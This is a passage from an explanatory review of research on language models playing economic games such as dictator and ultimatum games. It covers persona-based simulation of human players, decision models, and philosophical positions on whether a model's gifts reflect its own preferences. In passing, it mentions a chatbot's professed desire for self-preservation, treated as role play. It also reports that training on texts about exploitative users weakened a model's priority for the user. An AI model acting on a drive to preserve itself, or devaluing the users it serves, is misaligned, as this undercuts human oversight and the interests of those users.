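The traits helped responders much more than proposers. Without them, all three models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins out of 100. Adding the traits made acceptance rise gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. Gemini's offers moved from almost always 40 coins to a sharp peak at 50, which reduced their distance from human offers without producing a realistic spread.

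Kitadai and colleagues suggest that responding is easier because a responder only has to judge an offer, and traits such as dislike of inequality bear directly on that judgement. A proposer also has to guess what the other player will accept. The people who supplied the traits were not the people who played the human games, so the experiment can't show that a simulated player chose as the person it was based on would have. Adding more traits did not always help. Gemini's responses were twice as far from people's with 21 traits as with six.

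*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) based its descriptions of players on what people had done in earlier games. One language model read a participant's actions and any messages or survey answers, then scored features of their behaviour from 0 to 10, citing evidence. Another model played the game after being given one of these profiles. The researchers added features to the profile one at a time, keeping only those that improved the match with human behaviour, and then tested the result on new participants who played under different rules.

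In repeated public goods games, the most useful feature was how sharply someone cuts contributions after others behave badly. In three-way bargaining over chips, it was a tendency to propose large packages, and in variants of the shekel game, sensitivity to the payoffs. The table gives each simulation's score on the new rules, where 0 is the score of an uninformed guess and 100 is about the score a second group of people would get.

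| Game | No profile | Best general-purpose persona | One feature | All features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Shekel game | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

These are the best results so far for a simulation under new rules, and a single well-chosen feature did at least about as well as a full profile. But the public goods scores compare the earnings of whole groups, so they don't show that individual contributions had the right spread. The shekel game scores pool requests from many sets of payoffs. When Na and colleagues checked the requests separately for each set, the simulation without a profile did better. The profiled players made high and low requests about as often as people do overall, but often under the wrong payoffs.

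The profiles also didn't carry over reliably between games. The shekel-game feature lowered the public goods score from −1 to −68. The best feature also changed when the researchers used different models. They caution that a feature can improve predictions without measuring a stable trait, and that a simulation can match people's choices even if its profiles describe those people inaccurately.

### Models that return probabilities

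A decision model is an AI model trained to choose among options instead of writing text. It takes a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one step, so it doesn't need repeated sampling. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten decision models with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. They used seven roles from the games that Mei and colleagues used, and grouped the amounts into ten ranges.

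The four leading decision models came closer to the human distribution than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, with no clear difference in the other. The language models did better at matching the most common human choice. Their prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant.", so the result shows that recent assistants still give a narrow range of answers, but it doesn't show whether a human role would widen that range. In a separate survey about household spending, adding "Act like a human" didn't change the overall pattern for the seven models the researchers checked, but they didn't try this in the games.

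Spreading answers evenly over the ten ranges accounts for most of the decision models' advantage. With one of the two answer formats, Perplexity's model was closer to people than GPT-6 Sol was, by 18.9% of the range of possible answers, and an even spread would have been closer by 16.5%. Across the four leading models and both answer formats, five of the eight results were closer to people than the even spread was, by at most 2.4% of the range, and three were further away.

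A spread of probabilities may also reflect a decision model's uncertainty about the best option rather than differences between people. Some human variety is carelessness, which these models mostly don't reproduce. In a job-choice experiment that Saxena and colleagues also used, an estimated 25% to 30% of applicants chose at random, while all but one of the AI models did so less than 10% of the time.

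### Who decides how generous the players are?

In the two-persona example, the researcher set the share of players who give half at 56% to match the human average. If people had given 10% on average, the researcher would have used the same model and personas but had only 20% of the players give half. The average gift in a fitted simulation is therefore evidence about the people who supplied the data, and it can't show how generous the model is.

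*General Social Agents* did the same with levels of self-interest. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) used an even more direct control, with prompts for the two extremes of a personality trait and a way to move a language model gradually from one to the other. Payouts in a dictator game changed with honesty-humility and agreeableness but not with emotionality, as in studies of people. The model had learned which traits go with giving, but the researchers decided how much of each trait it had.

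Nobody fitted GPT-4o's answers to the new two-stage games, so its success there shows some ability to work out what a person with given motives would choose. That ability is useful for simulating people, but users can't infer from it how GPT-4o would divide money when no one has set its level of self-interest.

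## Which choice, if either, is the model's own preference?

Suppose again that a model gives away $5 of $10 when the prompt addresses it as an AI assistant and $2 when the prompt tells it to choose as a human participant. There are four positions on what the model itself prefers. The first is that the $5 is the model's own choice. The second is that neither amount is, because the assistant is also a role. The third is that only what stays constant across roles counts as the model's preference. The fourth is that the game can't show what the model prefers, because the model neither receives nor needs the money.

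The disagreement is partly about what "preference" means. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use it for a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether a model feels anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act. In the first sense, each amount reveals a disposition in some role, and the dispute is about whether either disposition belongs to the model. Most of the writers below discuss minds or desires in general, so applying their views to a dictator game goes further than they do.

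### The assistant's choice

The case for treating the $5 as the model's own preference starts with the fact that assistants take real actions. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that when an assistant makes purchases or sends emails for a user, there is little difference between playing an assistant and being one. If an assistant splits a real budget equally, the other side gets half, whatever the model might have chosen in another role. By contrast, the model usually plays a human participant only for the length of an experiment.

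*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for what could own a preference, including the model as a whole, the hardware it runs on, a single conversation and a persona. On several of the views it reviews, an owner of desires needs reasonably coherent ones, because incoherent desires can't be used to predict behaviour and give their owner no clear interests. The whole model fits this requirement poorly because its behaviour can differ wildly between contexts, which is one reason the philosopher David Chalmers rejects it as a candidate. The $5 and $2 choices are a mild example of such a difference. The assistant, taken by itself, may be much more consistent.

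Chalmers's view makes it hard to speak of the model's preference at all. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to quasi-agents with "quasi-desires", states that work like desires whether or not they are real ones. He ties each quasi-agent to a conversation. The $5 and $2 choices come from separate conversations, so on this view they belong to different quasi-agents and nobody has to reconcile them. But it also means that a researcher who runs the assistant prompt 100 times has asked 100 quasi-agents once each.

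Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates, a persona within a single conversation and a persona that the same model takes on in many conversations. Only the second would give the 100 replies a single owner. They think neither can be easily dismissed, but they don't choose between them.

Some philosophers doubt that the owner of a preference lasts through even one conversation. Jonathan Birch, as Beckmann and Butlin report, argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of text generation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward the results of its internal processing of earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to that earlier processing. In a one-shot game, the owner only has to last from the instructions to the answer, and these connections span that interval.

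A more serious difficulty is that there may be no single assistant. System prompts can change how generously a model plays, so the assistant in one company's product might give $5 and another company's might give $7. One answer is that people also act differently at work and at home, and we still credit them with preferences if the differences are modest. By that standard, the case for a preference is stronger for Claude 3 Haiku, which stayed close to an equal split in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, than for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose gifts varied a great deal. It matters less that the $5 came from training, since a person's taste for fairness is still their own if their parents taught it to them.

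### One more role

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds explain the second position with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would settle on an object at the start. The chatbot gives only answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the remaining objects. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits its answers, and on another run it may name a different one.

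They argue that the same is true of the chatbot's character. The chatbot never commits to one role, and each piece of text narrows the set of roles it could be playing. On this view, $5 is what an "AI assistant" character would give and $2 is what a "human participant" character would give, because the two descriptions narrow the set differently. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) defends a related view, that conversations with chatbots are a form of make-believe. It could then be true within the make-believe that the assistant wants to share, even if nothing outside it does.

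One objection is that the human and assistant roles aren't equal. Post-training makes the assistant the default role, and some models kept identifying as an AI when Lu and colleagues gave them a human profession. If a model could still play any of many characters, the amount it gives should also vary from run to run, but GPT-4o gave exactly half in all 100 runs of Wang, Yao and colleagues' dictator game with an assistant prompt.

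Defenders can reply that a role the model plays by habit is still a role, and that identical gifts show only that all the remaining characters agree about money. But they could dismiss almost any result this way unless they also say what would turn a role into a real preference. Shanahan's later paper suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between the two, though it treats a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as mere role play because there is no self worth preserving. Researchers normally start each economic game in a fresh session, so the player they test has no memory of earlier games, even if the commercial product has a persistent memory.

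### What stays constant

Some writers picture all of a model's personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent, nicknamed the "Shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction. If that agent has preferences, they should appear in every persona. In the $10 case, both roles give something and neither gives more than half, so the model's own preference could be no more specific than giving something, up to half. If a third role gave nothing, that would rule out even a preference for giving something.

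A model that imitated every role perfectly would show no consistent pattern across them, so any pattern that remains may only be a failure of imitation. Some consistent patterns also aren't preferences in any useful sense. Several of the 20 models that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, regardless of the tasks on offer. Researchers can cancel out this bias by randomising the order. They can look inside the model to find out whether the roles share anything deeper.

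In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied preferences between tasks instead of money. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to give each task a utility, a number that is higher for tasks the model picks more often. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations. The training data came only from the default assistant, with no persona in the prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

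Next, the researchers applied the same probe to Gemma while it played other personas. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24, even though those utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's utilities badly. The researchers could also change choices by adding the direction the probe had found to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Across six personas, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%.

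The personas therefore seem to share a way of marking an option as good, but the options they mark depend on the persona. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences that every persona leaned towards. In the $10 case, the same internal direction might mark $5 as the best gift for the assistant and $2 as the best gift for the human participant. Someone who holds the third position could then cite a shared mechanism, but not a shared preference.

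The sharing may also be limited to some models and some kinds of persona. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, and the same method of changing choices didn't work in Qwen. The probe also didn't transfer between Qwen's default assistant and a version further trained to behave like a sadist.

### The missing stake

The fourth position starts from the fact that a model can't spend the money it keeps. Cook and colleagues' estimates of guilt, the dislike of having more than the other player, show why this matters. Suppose a player values each unit of its own money at *v*. For a gift *p* of up to half of the total, the utility function becomes

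*U* = *v*(1 − *p*) − *β*(1 − 2*p*) = (*v* − *β*) + (2*β* − *v*)*p*,

where *β* is guilt. The player gives half if *β* is greater than *v*/2. The standard function sets *v* at 1, so an equal split implies a *β* above ½. If the model's own money is worth nothing to it, *v* is 0 and any guilt at all is enough. A model that always gives $5 could therefore dislike inequality intensely, or it could have a slight leaning towards equal numbers and nothing to lose by following it. The $2 is no more informative about the model, because the prompt asks it to portray someone who can use the money.

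People also play many games for imaginary money, and the MobLab players, many of them unpaid, behaved broadly like laboratory subjects. Hypothetical choices may reveal a student's preferences because the student has uses for $10 and can imagine giving them up. An assistant in an experiment has no such uses, however much it has read about money, so its hypothetical choices may not reveal its preferences in the same way.

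This defence of the fourth position covers only money that the model is supposed to keep. It doesn't extend to an assistant dividing a user's budget, because then someone really ends up with less.

### For whom is the assistant choosing?

In Einwiller and colleagues' prompt, the assistant divides the money between itself and a participant. In ordinary use, the share it doesn't give away would usually belong to the user. The assistant would then be giving away $5 of the user's money, and whether that was a good choice would depend partly on what the user wanted.

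*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment that makes this standard explicit. Participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent. The agent used this information to choose among new lotteries for them, and its choices could determine their bonus. Any taste for risk of its own would have made the agent a worse representative. By the same standard, an assistant should give $2 when acting for someone who would give $2, and $5 when acting for someone who would give $5. Neither amount would be the assistant's own preference, though it might prefer to do what its users want.

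Other people also have views about what such an assistant should do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured these views in two experiments. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game, on a scale from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). Half rated decisions made by a person, and the other half rated decisions that the person had delegated to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others find acceptable, not their private opinions.

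The equal split had the highest average rating in both groups, which fits the assistant's $5 better than the $2. But every gift from £0 to £7 was less acceptable from a language model than from a person, by 0.17 at £2, 0.21 at £4 and 0.20 at £5. There was no clear difference for gifts of £8 or more.

Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike low offers from a machine. On average, the gap in approval was larger for gifts below half than for gifts above half. But the model lost about as much approval for an equal split as for a gift of £2, so some of the effect may come from a dislike of delegating the decision at all.

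In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Rejecting a low offer was no more acceptable when it came from a language model than when it came from a person, but rejecting an offer of 6 or more out of 10 was more acceptable, by 0.12 to 0.17. Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that a model shouldn't be too generous with the money of the person it represents. If so, it's odd that very large gifts from a model didn't lower people's approval of it in the dictator game. People may instead suspect that an unusually generous offer from a machine is a mistake. When a model responded to offers on someone's behalf, its rejections were about as acceptable as a person's.

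### Choices that the model has to carry out

One way to give a choice a consequence is to make the model do what it chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues showed 20 models two tasks at a time. Each model named its choice on the first line and then had to start that task. They describe the task, rather than money, as the stake.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. The models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length. A preference for writing less can't explain this, because it would apply equally to the creative tasks. The difference was generally bigger in more capable models.

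Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have trained in this preference on purpose, since they want assistants that do boring work. But the researchers didn't test base models, so the aversion could have come from the many human complaints about boring work in the training text.

*Social Priors* uses this forced choice to find out whom a model would rather work for. The researchers took 60 tasks, half creative and half tedious, and wrote five versions of each: a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does the task for its own interest, no one will read the result, or the model may choose freely. They always paired two different tasks and showed each pair in both orders. From 2,272 comparisons per model, they estimated a utility for each beneficiary, adjusting for tedium and for any tendency to pick the first or second option.

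If two options differ in utility by *d*, the usual version of this method gives the preferred one a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of being chosen. The table shows the estimated utility advantage of helping the user and the corresponding probability. The third column is for copies of the model trained on documents that describe AI users as exploitative.

| Helping the user compared with | Original Qwen3-32B | After training on exploitative users |
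|---|---:|---:|
| Helping a third party | 1.57 (83%) | 0.15 (54%) |
| Serving the model's own interest | 2.82 (94%) | 0.90 (71%) |
| Work that no one will read | 2.94 (95%) | 1.40 (80%) |

A model that puts its own interest this far below the user's gives up very little when it hands $5 to a stranger in a dictator game. It might be less willing to part with a user's $5. The third column shows that these priorities aren't fixed, because reading about badly behaved users shrank them.

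The choice in these experiments has only a weak consequence for the model. *Social Priors* measured it from the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", before the model had done any work. In another of their experiments, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cut the model off after 300 tokens, though it couldn't know this when it chose. Avoiding tedious work also doesn't prove that the work is a burden to the model. Still, the model can do a task it has picked, whereas it can never spend the $5 it keeps.

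### A test of the four positions

To test the four positions, researchers should run the same game with four prompts, which tell the model to play as an assistant, as a particular human, as a typical human, or with no role given. In each game, the player decides how much of $10 to give to the same anonymous person. Researchers should also vary whether the rest goes to the player, to a stranger, or to someone who has asked the player to decide. When the model plays as an assistant, the person who asked is the user.

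The prompts for the four roles should differ only in one sentence, kept in the same place and layout, because the format of a persona alone can change how a model plays. The assistant prompt would say "You are an AI assistant," the no-role prompt would omit the sentence, and the typical-person prompt would ask for the choice of a typical participant. For the particular human, the researchers could write short descriptions of 20 people and use each once with every wording of the game. Repeating one description 200 times would show only how the model plays that person.

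Four roles and three recipients make 12 conditions. Each condition uses ten wordings of the game, sampled twenty times each, so each model gives 200 replies per condition and 2,400 in all.

Two hundred samples of a single wording would cost the same but tell us less. Suppose the average gift varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *s*, and that replies to the same wording vary with a standard deviation of *r*. With *W* wordings and *n* samples of each, the standard error of the overall average is

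√(*s*²/*W* + *r*²/(*W* × *n*)).

If *s* and *r* are both $1, ten wordings with twenty samples each give a standard error of about $0.32, while one wording with 200 samples gives about $1.00. Adding more samples of that one wording hardly helps because it reduces only the second term. The researcher also can't estimate *s* from one wording, so the usual calculation would include only the second term and give a standard error of $0.07, leaving the researcher no way to notice the problem.

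Choices are likely to differ between wordings. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used ten paraphrases of each general question about a model's principles, then put the same issue to the model in specific scenarios. They found that minor changes to a prompt often reversed the choice. Their scenarios were hypothetical, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues point out, but a dictator game without real money is hypothetical too. They also advise starting a new session for every prompt, because a model may try to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

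A second part of the test would replace the money with work. The model would get 20 items, decide how many to leave to another player, and do the others itself. A second session would do the items it left. The researchers would run this in all four roles, once with tedious items and once with creative items of about the same length. A model that leaves more items to the other player when they are tedious is treating tedium as something to avoid.

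| Position | The model's own preference in the $10 case | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's choice | $5 | Assistant and no-role gifts agree and stay near $5 in almost every wording | Assistant gifts vary between wordings as much as gifts in the human roles |
| One more role | Neither amount | Each role has its own typical gift, and rewording moves the assistant's as easily as the others | The assistant's gift stays the same in every wording and carries over into the human roles |
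| What stays constant | At most, giving something but no more than half | Some pattern appears in all four roles, such as smaller gifts when the rest belongs to the person who asked | The roles share no pattern beyond habits such as favouring round numbers |
| The missing stake | The game can't show one | The assistant gives no less when it keeps the rest than when a stranger gets it, but leaves more of the tedious work than of the creative work to the other player | The assistant gives less when it keeps the rest |

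The most useful comparison for the fourth position is between the player and the stranger. A player who wants money should give less when it can keep the rest. If the model does this only in the human roles, it may simply be portraying people who want money.

The test separates the first two positions less well. If the assistant gave $5 under all ten wordings, supporters of the first position would call that a preference, while supporters of the second could still call it a well-learned role. They would have to disagree about something else, such as whether the assistant needs a lasting memory before it can want anything. Gifts that ranged from $1 to $9 depending on the wording would be a much bigger problem for the first position than for the second.

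Changing who gets the rest of the money could also reveal a preference that the ordinary dictator game misses. Suppose the assistant gave away $5 of $10 when it kept the rest, $5 when a stranger got the rest, and $3 when the user did. It would be treating its own money like a stranger's and holding back an extra $2 for the user. A researcher who ran only the first condition would see an even split and couldn't tell that the assistant favored the user.
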